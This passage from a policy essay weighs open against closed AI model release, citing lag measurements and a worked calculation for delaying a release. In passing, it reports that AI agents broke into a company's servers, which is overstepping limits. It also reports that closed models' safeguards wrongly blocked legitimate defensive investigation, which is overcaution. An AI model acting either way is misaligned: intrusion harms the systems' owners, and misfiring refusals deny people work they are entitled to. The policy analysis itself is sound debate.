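The closed models can pull ahead in the same way. In April 2026, two closed models produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match them on the same schedule. The Decoder reported that when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open model, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models at developing exploits. In October, when GLM-5.3 was the best open model, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed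 closed ones by six to seven months in cyber ability as a whole.

These measurements provide little evidence about biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields. If the main open developers all used data filtering, the lag for a particular biological hazard could be longer than the average. If one of them didn't, the lag would depend on that developer alone. CAISI's findings, published by its parent agency NIST, show that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, which gives some reason for concern here.

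### Openness against the chance to withdraw

Open models have benefits that hosted ones can't fully match. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. A laboratory can build on one without worrying that the provider will change or retire it during a study. Researchers need a model's weights to examine how it works inside, and the research in Deep Ignorance depended on training, altering and publishing models.

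Open models can also help defenders directly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. It used open models instead, according to CBS News. The same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, published a letter urging policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Some of these companies profit from open models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument.

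A mistaken decision to release a model is permanent. Judge Warren's argument about the disparity of risk is more convincing here than in its original form, because holding a model back for a few months is less restrictive than an indefinite ban, and testing during that time may reveal something that changes the decision.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hazard, and three months of hosted use would reveal such a hazard 60% of the time. Waiting three months then has a 3% chance of preventing a harmful release. The wait is worthwhile if the harm from such a release would be more than about 33 times the benefit of having the model three months earlier. That could easily be true of a model that helps novices with biological weapons, but probably not of a small translation model.

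The case for withholding a model is weaker if an equally capable open model already exists, because waiting then prevents little of the harm and still denies the public the benefits. The balance of harm and benefit also changes if several developers are each waiting to see whether another releases first. The case for waiting is therefore strongest for the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, whose developer has the least evidence from earlier releases about how people will use that ability.
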